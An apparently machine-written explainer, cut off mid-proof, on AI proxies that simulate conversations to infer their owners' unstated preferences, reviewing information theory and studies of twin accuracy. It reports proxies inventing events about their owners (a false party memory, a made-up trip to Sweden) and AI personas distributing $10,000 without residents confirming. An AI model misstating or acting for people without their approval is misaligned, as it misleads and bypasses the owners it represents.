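# Simulated conversations between AI proxies as a way to find people's unstated preferences, and how proxies misrepresent the people they stand for

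## What is a hidden preference, and how might AI proxies reveal it?

An AI proxy is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that speaks or acts for one person, its owner. Several research groups and start-ups now let proxies talk to each other while the owners do something else. They hope these simulated conversations will show what the owners want but have not said, such as whom they would like to meet, which flatmate would suit them, or how they would vote on a bill they have not read. Many of these proxies are twins, which means the developer wants the program to imitate the owner, including the owner's bad habits, as well as to be useful.

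### Stated, revealed and hidden preferences

A preference is a comparison that a person makes between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its standard form as a person preferring X to Y. Suppose that Ruth is looking for a flatmate. If she writes in her advert that she wants a non-smoker, she has stated a preference. If she turns down a smoker who offers more rent and takes a non-smoker who offers less, her choice reveals the same preference, even if she never states it.

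Economists have long tried to infer people's preferences from their choices alone. In the simplest version, they assume that a person who picks X when Y is also available considers X at least as good as Y. The encyclopedia gives an example in which this kind of inference fails. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she takes nothing because she is polite. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. A host who sees only the choice she made will wrongly conclude that she does not want an apple.

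A hidden preference is one that the owner has not stated. It can stay hidden for four quite different reasons, and Ruth has one of each:

- Nobody asked. She minds a great deal about overnight guests, but the listing site has fields only for rent, smoking and pets.
- She cannot put it into words. Some candidates leave her uneasy and others don't, and she has no idea what the difference is.
- She would not disclose it. She is lonely and hopes for someone who will eat dinner with her, which she finds too embarrassing for an advert.
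- She has not formed it yet. One candidate has a parrot. Ruth has never lived with an animal and has no view on parrots.

People who build these systems have encountered the same reasons in practice. At Edge Esmeralda (2026), a month-long pop-up village in Healdsburg, California, the organisers provided residents with 239 personal AI agents. Cosmos Institute, one of the two organisations that ran the experiment, describes it in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. The account uses the term "ambient intents" for wants that people have but don't voice, and attributes their reticence to the effort of making a request and the fear of looking vulnerable. About 4% of the intentions that residents shared with their agents concerned matters such as grief, identity or spiritual seeking.

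Ruth's missing view on parrots differs from the other cases because there may be no preference to find. If she would reach the same answer however she came to think about it, a proxy could reveal that preference. But her answer might depend on how the question came up. Some psychologists hold that people often construct their preferences when asked, and that the wording influences them. If they are right about Ruth, a program that outputs "she wouldn't mind a parrot" has only produced one of several answers she might have reached.

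Scholars have also long disagreed about what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences only as patterns of choice, so a preference that a person has never expressed or acted on can only be a forecast. Philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind think there is already a fact about what Ruth prefers, which a proxy can get right or wrong. In practice, both groups would have to test the proxy against what Ruth later says or does.

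### How a language model plays a person

A language model calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. It adds one of these to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text. Training on an enormous body of writing sets the probabilities. The prompt is the text the model starts from, usually instructions, background and the conversation so far. A persona card is the part of the prompt that describes the owner.

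The card does not change the model, so the same model can play Ruth from one card and the parrot's owner from another. Some developers, however, also retrain the model on the speech of the person it represents. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) explains that cards work because the training text records a wide range of human behaviour, and a narrow enough context brings out a believable piece of it.

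No card covers everything, and the model fills the gaps with something plausible. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a reporter describes an agent that a Stanford-led team made from a two-hour interview about his life. He asked it whether his family had dogs when he was growing up. It correctly said yes, although the only relevant details he had given were the dogs his parents and sister have today and a Colorado childhood full of camping trips. When he asked for an embarrassing memory, the agent described a college party where he lost his balance while dancing and fell onto a table of snacks, which never happened. Both answers were best guesses from scattered details, and nothing in the output showed which one was true. Anyone who uses a proxy to find unstated preferences relies on guesses like the one about the dogs, and has to accept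 that some will be false, like the one about the party.

### From material to action

Between Ruth and a claim about what Ruth wants there are several steps.

An AI proxy is built from material about the person it represents, such as messages, old adverts, a questionnaire or an interview. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recorded video calls between strangers. Each persona card held a person's age, sex, education and self-rated personality, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from that person's other calls, with the names masked. Good material is hard to get. At Edge Esmeralda, people gave only limited answers to the set-up questions, so the organisers suggested that they ask their usual chatbot to write down the information it had about them, edit it and give it to the new agent.

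The developer then puts the card into a prompt with instructions, and the result is the proxy. What the instructions ask for matters a good deal. If Ruth avoids the subject of dirty dishes, her twin should avoid it too, while a proxy that only serves her interests should bring it up. (A user simulator is a different tool. It plays an invented or reconstructed user so that developers can train or test some other agent, and it represents nobody.)

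The two proxies then hold a simulated conversation. Ruth's proxy writes a message, the software passes it to the candidate's proxy, and the reply comes back the same way. Each proxy works only from its own card. The model picks its words partly at random, so a second run will differ from the first, which is why Ye and colleagues ran every pair four times. Conversations can be very short. At Edge Esmeralda, the agents held 11,593 negotiation sessions over possible introductions, and 82% ended within two exchanges.

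The readout is the step that turns a finished transcript into a rating, a ranking or a claim about the owner. After each call, Ye and colleagues asked each twin, "How much do you like your conversation partner?", on a scale from 1 to 7. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than taking the single number it would have written. For example, probabilities of 0.5 on 4, 0.3 on 5 and 0.2 on 6 give a rating of 4.7. They then averaged the ratings over both twins and all four runs.

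Other readouts give the conversation less weight. *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, describes a matching platform that narrows 200 candidates to five. Software first scores every candidate's profile, mostly on similar personality and shared interests. The twins of the best 20 then talk for three turns. The final score is 0.7 times the profile score plus 0.3 times the conversation score, so if Ruth used such a service to choose a flatmate, the chat between the proxies would carry less than a third of the weight.

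In the last step, the system either reports its results to someone or acts on them. Ruth might see five names with reasons, or her proxy might write to a candidate and arrange a viewing before she has seen any names. Edge Esmeralda used both arrangements. For introductions, the software identified 9,688 possible connections and showed residents 572 of them, of which they accepted 147 and started chatting. For the community fund, AI personas of residents evaluated proposals, an algorithm combined their evaluations, and $10,000 was distributed without the residents confirming the final allocation.

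### Three claims in the word "reveal"

The claim that simulated conversations reveal preferences may mean any of three things, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

They may mean that someone who reads the conversation, or its readout, correctly infers that Ruth wants company at dinner. The way to check this is to compare the inference with what Ruth later says or does, before she has seen the transcript.

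A conversation between proxies may reveal a hidden preference by prompting the owner to notice it. For example, Ruth might read that her proxy turned down a man with a parrot and realize that she would have said yes. She learns something even though the proxy was wrong, so the proxy doesn't need to be accurate for this to work. A researcher would have to show that a plain question ("How do you feel about birds?") would not have done as well, and that Ruth still holds the view a week later.

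Or they may mean disclosure, as when Ruth's proxy lets the other proxy know that she has to fill the room by the first of the month. Ruth already knew this, but now the candidate does too and can offer less rent, so disclosure can leave a proxy's owner worse off even when it is accurate.

The best example from Edge Esmeralda is a case of disclosure. One resident typed a message telling their agent that they would love to organise a trip to the coast. The agent passed this on to other residents' agents, and someone whose agent had mentioned the plan set up a group for it. The resident already knew about the wish before telling the agent. The introductions were much the same, since they drew on 505 intents that participants had communicated to their agents. Cosmos Institute also suggests that agents may help people clarify half-formed intentions, which would be prompting, but it has no measurements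 of this.

### Where the idea came from

People proposed software to represent citizens before the technology existed to build it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces these proposals to "e-democracy" in 2005, "deliberationware" in 2007, and then César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" in 2019. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* starts from the failure of online direct democracy to hold people's attention. Chile's Senador Virtual project put real bills before the public for over a decade and got a few thousand votes on each. Since people lack time more than they lack ways to take part, Hidalgo proposed a digital twin that would predict its owner's vote on a bill, and which the owner would correct when it was wrong. The votes would be unofficial and non-binding, and he thought the technology was "not yet ready".

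In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo tested language models as digital twins of citizens, using policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The twins predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumes citizens simply follow their political side, but they did not talk to one another.

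The method of having AI agents talk to each other came from Smallville, the simulated town in *Generative Agents*. Park, Morris and their colleagues wrote a one-paragraph description of each of 25 invented characters, a forerunner of the persona card. They connected ChatGPT to a memory that stored each character's experiences and added the relevant ones to the prompt. They then gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, invitations spread through the town, characters asked each other to the party as dates, and several turned up at the right time. The agents also embellished their memories with things that had not happened, but this did no harm because the characters did not represent real people.

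That changed with agents made from interviews. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and put each person's transcript into an agent's prompt. In the latest version of the study, these agents match their interviewees' answers on 69.4% of questions from a standard social survey. When the interviewees retake the survey two weeks later, they match their own earlier answers on 79.5%.

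Pixel Societies, a 2026 prototype by three developers in London, uses AI proxies to match people for dating and friendship. Each agent draws on its owner's public posts, photos and answers to a questionnaire, and the agents meet in a pixel-art world to find out which owners should meet. A WIRED reporter tried it that spring. According to Urgente24's *El fin del levante tradicional*, an Argentine retelling of his article, his agent spoke in journalistic clichés, invented a trip to Sweden and cut conversations short with a line about skipping the formalities. It still arranged coffees and beers with other agents. The developers expect more data to help. The psychologist Paul Eastwick doubts it, because he thinks hobbies, values and occupation hardly predict whether two people will get on. Still, the demand is understandable. *Can AI improve your dating life?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Nicole Ellison,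 a University of Michigan professor who studies online relationships, calling matchmaking "a form of labor" that people would gladly hand over.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence on proxies comes as correlations. A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.277 between their twins' ratings and how much the real people liked each other. If both follow a bell curve, then given two pairs of people, the pair the twins rated higher will be the pair that got on better about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

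Whether 0.277 is high depends partly on the best score anyone could reasonably expect. The same model reached only 0.321 when it read the transcript of the real call.

A 95% confidence interval accounts for chance in who took part. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The gap between 0.321 and 0.277 is 0.044, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.142. This interval includes zero, so we can't tell from the study whether the real transcript is any better than the simulated one.

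A baseline is a simpler prediction, made without the simulation, that the simulation has to beat. The choice of baseline can determine whether a result looks strong. In the *Cognibit* evaluation, recommendations picked at random scored 2.21 out of 5, those from simple profile rules scored 2.82, and those that also used twin conversations scored 3.08. The full system gains 0.87 points over random picks, but the conversations account for only 0.26 of that. Another language model gave the scores, using constructed profiles, so even the 0.26 is no evidence that real people would get along.

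For survey questions, a common baseline is the item mean, the average answer people give to a particular question. Nearly everybody wants a clean kitchen, so a proxy that says Ruth wants one can be right without having any information about her. People also have general tendencies in how they answer, such as rating everything as very important. The person-by-item signal is what remains of a person's answers after removing the item mean and that person's general tendency, and keeping only what they would repeat if asked again next month. For example, Ruth may be easygoing about nearly everything but unable to bear a radio at breakfast, which a flatmate would want to know and couldn't learn from averages.

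## Can a simulated conversation add information about a person?

Even if nothing on Ruth's card is relevant to radios at breakfast, her twin can hold a long conversation about them. It may turn down a candidate who likes the morning news and explain why. A short argument from information theory, the mathematics of communication, implies that nobody can learn more about Ruth from this conversation than from the card. The argument is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to.

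### The data processing inequality

Let T be Ruth's preference on some question, D the material about her and C the simulated conversation. The developer puts D into a fixed model, which generates C. The randomness in the model's wording is unrelated to Ruth, so T can affect C only through D. Statisticians call this a Markov chain and write it as T → D → C.

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose half of all people mind a radio at breakfast. Before we read anything about Ruth, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether she does. If her material points to the right answer 70% of the time, about 0.88 bits remain after we read it, so the mutual information between T and D is about 0.12 bits.

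The data processing inequality states that, in such a chain,

I(T;C) ≤ I(T;D)

where I(T;C) is the mutual information between the preference and the conversation. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of university course notes, sums it up as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof needs only the chain rule, by which the information in D and C together equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. We can start with either:

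I(T;D,C) = I(T;D) + I(T;C|D)

I(T;D,C) = I(T;C) + I(T;D|C)

The term I(T;C|D) measures what the conversation adds for someone who already has the material. It is zero because, given D, C does not depend on T. That leaves I(T;D) = I(T;C) + I(T;D|C). Since I(T;D|C) can't be negative, I(T;C) can't be larger than I(T;D).

The first of those two lines also shows that reading the card and the transcript together is no better than reading the card alone. If Ruth had a sister whose card matched hers word for word, the model would produce the same range of conversations for both women, and no number of them could show which sister minds the radio.

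The transcript could still keep everything relevant in the card. In Xie's example, the number of heads in a series of tosses of a bent coin is as good as the full sequence for estimating the bend. But a three-minute chat about rent will probably leave out something relevant.

### Repeated runs

Suppose the developer runs Ruth's conversation four times, and her twin turns down the radio lover every time. If the runs were independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, then starting from even odds, the odds that Ruth would do the same would be (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

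But every run simulates what D suggests, so if D is misleading, all four are wrong. The correct figure is still 70%, and it would be the same after a thousand runs.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out the same problem for courts. A classical theorem holds that if each juror is right more often than not, and jurors err independently, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. But suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and every juror sees that same hair. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. Depending on the standard of proof, even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors might not justify a conviction.

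Extra jurors do help when some misread the evidence, because a majority can correct for those errors, and extra runs help in the same way. If the material is right 70% of the time and each run follows it only 80% of the time, a single run is right 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). When four runs agree, they are right just under 70% of the time. So Ye and colleagues had good reason to average four runs per pair, but those runs don't count as four observations of the real people. A developer who saves simulated conversations to the card risks the same mistake, because a later run will then seem to confirm an earlier run's guess.

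Pollsters who use simulated respondents have a similar problem. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) give an example where the true figure is 40% but the simulated respondents average 60%. With half a dozen simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is narrow but no longer contains 40%. To address this, they use questions that real people have already answered to find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human result often enough. For yes-or-no questions, they interpret that number as how many human respondents the model is worth.

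### General knowledge in the model

The inequality assumes an ideal reader who has all the statistics that link what people write to what they want. Nobody has those, but a language model has absorbed a rough version from its training text. If Ruth wrote on her card that she works nights, the model can connect night shifts with a dislike of morning noise, even if the person reading the transcript wouldn't have. That reader learns something, though it applies equally to anyone with the same card.

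A proxy that is told nothing about a person has only general knowledge to draw on. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tests how well models simulate people's privacy decisions. In one run, GPT-5.4 received questions about medical chatbots but no persona. According to the summary of its reasoning, it chose to "simulate a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes".

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how good this general knowledge is. They asked about 2,900 Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. An example story, which was not in the survey, describes Mia, a touring folk musician who collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. In the survey stories, the researchers varied details such as income and age at death. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs, with a prompt that described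 its role only as an adult American. The survey results had not yet been published, so the model could not have learned them in training.

Because people chose each story about half the time, the correlations translate directly into rates of agreement:

| Compared with a respondent's choice | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another respondent | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
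| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same respondent, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

The model predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does, partly because people are erratic. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that respondents behave as if they answered at random 30% of the time, compared with 6% to 9% for the model. With this noise removed, on average 80% of people prefer the same life in a pair. The model picks the majority's choice in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons first.

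The model also did well on some trade-offs. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much income people would give up for a longer life or for less hardship at work. The model's valuations came within 50% of the human ones when it answered directly, but it overvalued longevity by 126% when it reasoned first.

All of this concerns people in general. The researchers write that testing whether models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish". In the main experiment, the model had no information about who was choosing, so it could not answer differently for people in the majority and people in the minority. Their estimates imply that a program that always sided with the majority would match about 70% of choices, while one that had each respondent's true preference would match about 85%. GPT-5.4 is already close to 70%. To reach 85%, a proxy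 would need information about its owner and would have to use that information well.

Abdel Haq and colleagues added each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt, then the answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, money, long life and so on. Those attitudes were fairly stable from one survey to the next and bear directly on the stories. The model's choices changed and became noisier, but they barely improved. With everything added, the correlation with human choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulations of people changing their minds, leaving demographics and personality out of the persona had no consistent effect on accuracy. One model got worse without the demographics and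 better when the personality data was also removed.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and these results suggest that a model can fall well short of it by failing to use what the card contains. However, age, family status and eight ratings are little information about a person, and a long interview might give better results.

### Readers with limited time and skill

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how hard something is to work out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in code. With unlimited computing power, an army could break the code and read the enemy's plans, so the coded messages already carry mutual information about those plans. An officer who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans until someone decodes the messages, even though decoding adds no mutual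 information.

Their definition starts with a set V of prediction methods that a particular reader can use. It compares the method in V that best predicts Y without seeing X with the one in V that best predicts Y from X. The usable information in X about Y is how much better the second method does, scored by the probability each gives to the true answer. If V contains every possible method, this equals mutual information. If V is smaller, processing X can increase the usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

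Suppose Ruth's material is five years of messages that include eleven scattered complaints about noise before 9 a.m. A candidate with ten minutes to read won't find them. But if her twin asks his twin whether he plays the radio at breakfast, he can learn from that one line that morning noise matters to her. This may be part of why, in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the model's ratings correlated better with real liking after a simulated call (0.277) than when it read only the two persona cards (0.181). Ye and colleagues attribute part of the signal to persona information expressed in dialogue.

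This is a real gain, but a conversation is only one way to get it. The developer could instead ask the model to list the things most likely to irritate Ruth, or to compare two cards at length before giving a rating. A fair test of simulated conversation would give these alternatives the same material and computing time as the conversation.

Processing can also produce nothing useful. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate the patterns that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data (their "epiplexity") from what stays unpredictable. They tested this on rows of binary cells, where each cell changes at every step according to its own state and its two neighbours', by training language models to predict a row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the models had little to learn and soon predicted the row perfectly. Another rule produced only noise,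 and a third produced rich patterns that the models learned slowly. All three rules took the same amount of computing. Running a conversation for longer might likewise bring out a pattern in Ruth's messages, or just add invented details.

Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess determine which positions are won, so a program with enough computing can work that out. Two proxies can't discover Ruth's tastes in the same way, because her card doesn't determine whether she would enjoy living with a parrot.

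### A second person, and the real Ruth

A conversation between two proxies draws on two cards, and some questions need both. Suppose two flatmates get on only if both rise early or both rise late, and people are split evenly between the two. Even if Ruth's card gives her exact hours, the chance that an unknown candidate matches her is still 50%. His card alone is no better, but the two cards together show whether they match. Mutual information can't fall when we add data, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show, so the limit on what a conversation can reveal about the match rises to what the two cards contain together. An ideal reader of both cards would still do at least as well as a reader of the transcript. And unless the candidate has met Ruth, his card gives no new information about whether she minds the radio.

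The process gains new information about Ruth when part of it depends on Ruth herself and not only on her material. If she reads the transcript and objects that she would never have said a particular line, her objection comes directly from her, and the chain T → D → C no longer describes the process.

A real offer can have the same effect. Suppose a real candidate offers £60 a month more in rent if he can have the radio on at breakfast. That is a fact about him that may not have been on either card. If Ruth refuses, we also learn that a quiet breakfast is worth more than £60 a month to her. But if her proxy refuses without asking her, it again computes its answer from her card, and we learn nothing new about what she wants.

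## Do conversations between AI twins predict how the real people get on?

A persona card can contain clues about a person that no reader has put together, and a conversation between two twins might bring them out. Testing this requires people who have met and rated each other, and enough other material on each person to build a twin without using anything from the meeting. Ye and colleagues found both in CANDOR, a research collection of 1,656 unscripted video calls between strangers. Each call lasted at least 25 minutes, and afterwards the callers rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7.

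### How the test worked

Many of CANDOR's 1,456 participants made several calls, so the researchers could build a person's twin from some calls and test it on another. They set aside 355 calls between 710 different people and used nothing from these calls to build the twins. Each pair's twins then held their own first conversation, and the researchers compared the twins' average rating with the real pair's average.

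The study's 5,680 simulated conversations cover four versions of each twin. The main results come from the plain version, with four conversations for each pair, or 1,420 in all. The other versions add training meant to make a twin sound like its owner. Every twin ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, because the CANDOR agreement bars researchers from sending the data to outside services. A stronger model might give different results.

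The researchers compared the twins with two baselines, both simple statistical formulas fitted on 574 other calls. One formula uses only the questionnaires that both people filled in. The other also uses each person's rating history, meaning how much they liked their partners in other calls, how much those partners liked them and how much they enjoyed the calls. The plain twins did not receive this history.

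Ye and colleagues ran the experiment in two rounds. Before the first, they settled on the calls, the versions of the twins, the baselines and the main comparison. They also sealed their predictions before loading the real ratings, so they couldn't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The simulated conversations in this round stopped after 40 turns, which turned out to cover only the opening of a 25-minute call. For the second round, they let the conversations run to about 1,300 words, fixed several technical faults and generated everything again. They had seen the real ratings by then, so the second round is exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

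### How much the simulated calls predicted

The correlations with the real people's liking, which compare the order of the pairs and not the exact ratings, were:

| Prediction made from | First round (pre-specified) | Second round (exploratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Questionnaires and rating history | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Both persona cards, no conversation | 0.181 | – |
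| Each person's own card, no conversation | – | 0.218 |
| Simulated call, plain twins | 0.231 | 0.277 |
| Real call, read by the same model | – | 0.321 |

The study's headline figure, 0.277, comes from the exploratory round. The pre-specified figure is 0.231, slightly below the figure for the questionnaires. Both are lower than the 0.330 for the formula with rating history. A flatmate service that already had its users' ratings of earlier flatmates would do better to use them in a simple formula than to rely on twins alone.

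Twins could still be useful if they add information the formula lacks. Suppose the formula predicts that a pair will average 5.8, but the pair averages 6.5, so the formula is 0.7 too low. A partial correlation removes what the formula predicts from both the twins' ratings and the real ones, then tests whether what remains of the twins' ratings also tends to be high for pairs like this one. For the simulated calls, the partial correlation is 0.156 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.262), so the twins seem to add some information. For the real calls, it is 0.189 (95% interval 0.081 to 0.293).

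It is less certain that the twins' ratings improve predictions in practice. When the researchers added these ratings to the formula and tested it on pairs they had not used to fit it, the correlation rose from 0.315 to about 0.34. The interval for this gain of 0.026 includes zero, running from −0.028 to 0.077. Adding a reading of the real call helped about as little, with a gain of 0.028 (interval −0.032 to 0.083). The gains are uncertain partly because the combined formula has to estimate an extra weight from limited data.

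Newcomers might benefit more because they have no rating history. The baseline for them is questionnaires alone, which score 0.216 on pairs not used to fit the model. Reading the real call adds 0.092 (interval 0.021 to 0.163). Reading the simulated call adds 0.062, but the interval (−0.014 to 0.134) again includes zero.

### Where the prediction comes from

A model could produce these correlations without using the conversation, for example by giving higher ratings whenever a persona card describes an agreeable person. Ye and colleagues tested for this with swap controls, which replace a single input with somebody else's. When the model read another pair's conversation, the correlation fell to 0.090 for real calls and −0.038 for simulated ones. Most of the correlation remained when they removed the reader's persona card or replaced it with a stranger's. Using a person's own card without any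 conversation gave a correlation of 0.218, but the partial correlation was only 0.014, so the card added almost nothing to the formula with rating history.

The researchers conclude that the new information reaches the reader through the conversation. That information must still come from the two cards, since the model generated the conversation from them. It most likely comes from the cards' speech excerpts, about 1,200 words per person, which neither formula used. In the comparisons without a conversation, the model gave a rating straight from the cards, so the study doesn't show whether a long written comparison of the same excerpts would have worked as well as a simulated call.

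### Twins that sound like their owners

Ye and colleagues' main pre-specified test on the simulated calls was whether twins predict better when they talk more like their owners. They used two common techniques to change how the twins talk. The first is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, which they trained on the participants' own speech and shared among all the twins. The second is a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal state while it writes. They derived a different vector for each person from that person's speech and personality scores. The four versions of the twins had neither technique, only the LoRA, only the steering vector, or both.

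Neither technique helped. In the first round, twins with both scored 0.154, which is 0.077 below the plain twins, with an interval from −0.192 to 0.039. That includes zero, so the pre-specified test shows no gain but doesn't establish a loss. The losses in the exploratory round were larger, and their intervals exclude zero:

| Version | Correlation, second round | Difference from plain twins | 95% interval |
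|---|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA | 0.129 | −0.148 | −0.263 to −0.030 |
| Personal steering | 0.004 | −0.273 | −0.398 to −0.142 |
| Both | 0.094 | −0.183 | −0.294 to −0.066 |

The transcripts suggest this happened because the LoRA and steering damaged the conversations, losing any useful information in them. Twins with the LoRA repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their conversations, compared with 6% for the plain twins and none for the real callers. Twins with steering alone repeated themselves in 38% and rambled, with a median turn of 18 words compared with four for real callers.

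The techniques also failed at imitation. In the first round, only 0.4% of a typical steering vector was specific to the person, and 79% of the steered conversations got stuck in loops. After retraining, the vectors differed between people, but a person's own vector fitted their speech no better than no vector. Turning a personality trait up lowered the model's questionnaire score on that trait. The experiment is therefore evidence against these two techniques, but a twin that talks like its owner might still better predict how the real people get on.

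### Which of the two liked the other more

If Ruth likes a candidate and he can't stand her, the pair's average rating is middling and hides the mismatch from both of them. Ye and colleagues therefore also compared each twin's rating with its own owner's. Most of these tests used transcripts of the real calls, so a poorly simulated conversation could not explain any differences between the two ratings.

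The twins' ratings correlated with their owners' at 0.23 to 0.24. They matched the owner's ratings slightly better than the partner's (a difference of 0.08, interval 0.01 to 0.15), so they contain some information about the individual. But in the 223 pairs where one person liked the other more, the twins' ratings correctly identified that person only 53–54% of the time, and the intervals include the 50% expected by chance. Predictions from the owners' past ratings alone were correct 56% of the time.

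The twins also rated partners too harshly, giving them 4.3 to 4.5 on average, while the real people gave 6.0. Adding the owner's average past rating to the prompt raised the twins' mean to 5.71 and nearly halved their error. It did less to help them tell partners apart. The correlation rose by 0.04 (interval −0.05 to 0.14) to 0.284. When the researchers used another person's rating history instead, the correlation fell to 0.005, which suggests that the twins mostly repeated the number they had been given. A formula combining the twin's original rating with the owner's history did at least as well as adding the history to the prompt, with a correlation of 0.301.

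The researchers therefore trained a separate component, which they call an appraisal head, to do the judging. After a call, the twin answers seven questions, such as whether it felt liked and whether it would talk to the partner again. The head is a small formula that predicts a rating from these answers and the owner's questionnaire and rating history. The researchers fitted it on the 574 other real calls and compared it with the same formula without the twin's answers.

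On those real calls, the twins' answers raised the correlation with the owners' ratings from 0.204 to 0.260, a comparison Ye and colleagues had pre-specified. The interval for the gain of 0.056 just includes zero (−0.001 to 0.111), but none of 200 random shuffles of the ratings produced a gain as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain disappeared when the twins answered the same questions from their cards alone.

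The head also worked on simulated calls, though these results are exploratory. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.378 with the pairs' average liking. Adding the head to the formula that includes rating history improved predictions for new pairs by 0.059 (interval 0.001 to 0.115). A head without the twins' answers improved them by 0.022 (interval −0.017 to 0.064), so more than a third of the benefit came from making better use of the history. The head correctly predicted who liked whom more about 61% of the time, with or without the twins' answers.

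Both main comparisons that the researchers specified in advance for CANDOR, on voice and on the appraisal head, have intervals that include zero. The clearest positive results for simulated calls come from the exploratory round and need to be repeated on new people.

### Is the simulation or the judgement at fault?

Twins may predict badly because the simulated conversation differs from the real one in ways that matter, or because the model misjudges conversations of either kind. Giving the same model both conversations to read helps to separate these causes. On CANDOR, switching from the real call to the simulated one lowers the correlation only from 0.321 to 0.277, a drop that could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues conclude that the judgement is weaker than the simulation.

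They got the opposite result in a pre-specified pilot on CaSiNo, a collection of dialogues in which two people negotiate over camping supplies. A model predicted how much 1,030 pairs liked each other afterwards. It scored 0.523 when it read the real negotiations and only 0.159 when it read negotiations between twins. A formula using information from before the negotiation scored 0.227. The model could judge a negotiation reasonably well, but the twins did not reproduce the real one. Perhaps people's feelings after a negotiation depend on what each side offered and conceded, which their personas may do little to determine.

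Good results on friendly chats between strangers therefore don't carry over to other kinds of conversation, such as the one Ruth and a candidate would need to have about the rent.

The diagnosis also depends on how good the reader is. If a better model got a correlation of 0.6 from the real CANDOR calls but still only 0.3 from the simulated ones, the simulation would be a serious weakness there too. The current reader works from text, so it misses tone of voice and facial expression. The ratings are also hard to predict because most people gave high ones, and a single question does little to separate a good call from a very good one.

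### A protocol for other studies

Ye and colleagues recommend six checks for any study that uses twins to predict how people will get on:

1. Compare the twins with a baseline that has the same information from before the meeting, including each person's past ratings.
2. Have the same model read the real interactions, to find out whether the simulation or the judgement loses the information.
3. Replace the persona card with another person's, and separately replace the conversation with another pair's, to find out which of them the prediction depends on.
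4. Test whether each twin's rating matches its owner's and whether the twins can tell who liked the other more, as well as testing pair averages.
5. If the twins have personal settings, check that a person's own settings work better than somebody else's.
6. Count how often the twins repeat themselves word for word, and compare this with real dialogue.

The checks need only the model's ratings, so a company or research group could publish the results without releasing anyone's conversations. None of the six compares the twins with a method that uses the same cards and computing time but no conversation.

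### Simulated dates

Dating is the most obvious market for this technology. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) argue that matching services should simulate how two people interact before judging whether they are compatible. In their system, one language model turns each person's profile into a persona of 300 to 500 words, and another plays both people on a date. Each reply has a public line and a private thought that the partner never sees.

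Another model, the "love observer", then reads the conversation and gives three ratings. Two estimate how each participant felt, and the third is an outsider's view of the couple. For the third, the prompt tells the model to act as a relationship psychologist and consider shared values, communication, attraction and long-term potential. The final score is a weighted sum of the three ratings, with weights fitted to pairs whose real outcomes are known.

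Shang and colleagues also offer a theorem, which states that better imitation of people leads to better matches. It rests on two hypotheses about relationships. One is that only a few critical moments determine the outcome, such as an argument over whose career comes first. The other is that people behave almost predictably in those moments. Let ε be the largest error in the probability that a twin assigns to any action in any situation, and let δ be a limit on how unpredictable people are in the critical moments. Then

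|R̂ − R| ≤ aε + bδ

where R̂ is the score from the simulation, R is the true score, and a and b are constants. The proof goes as follows:

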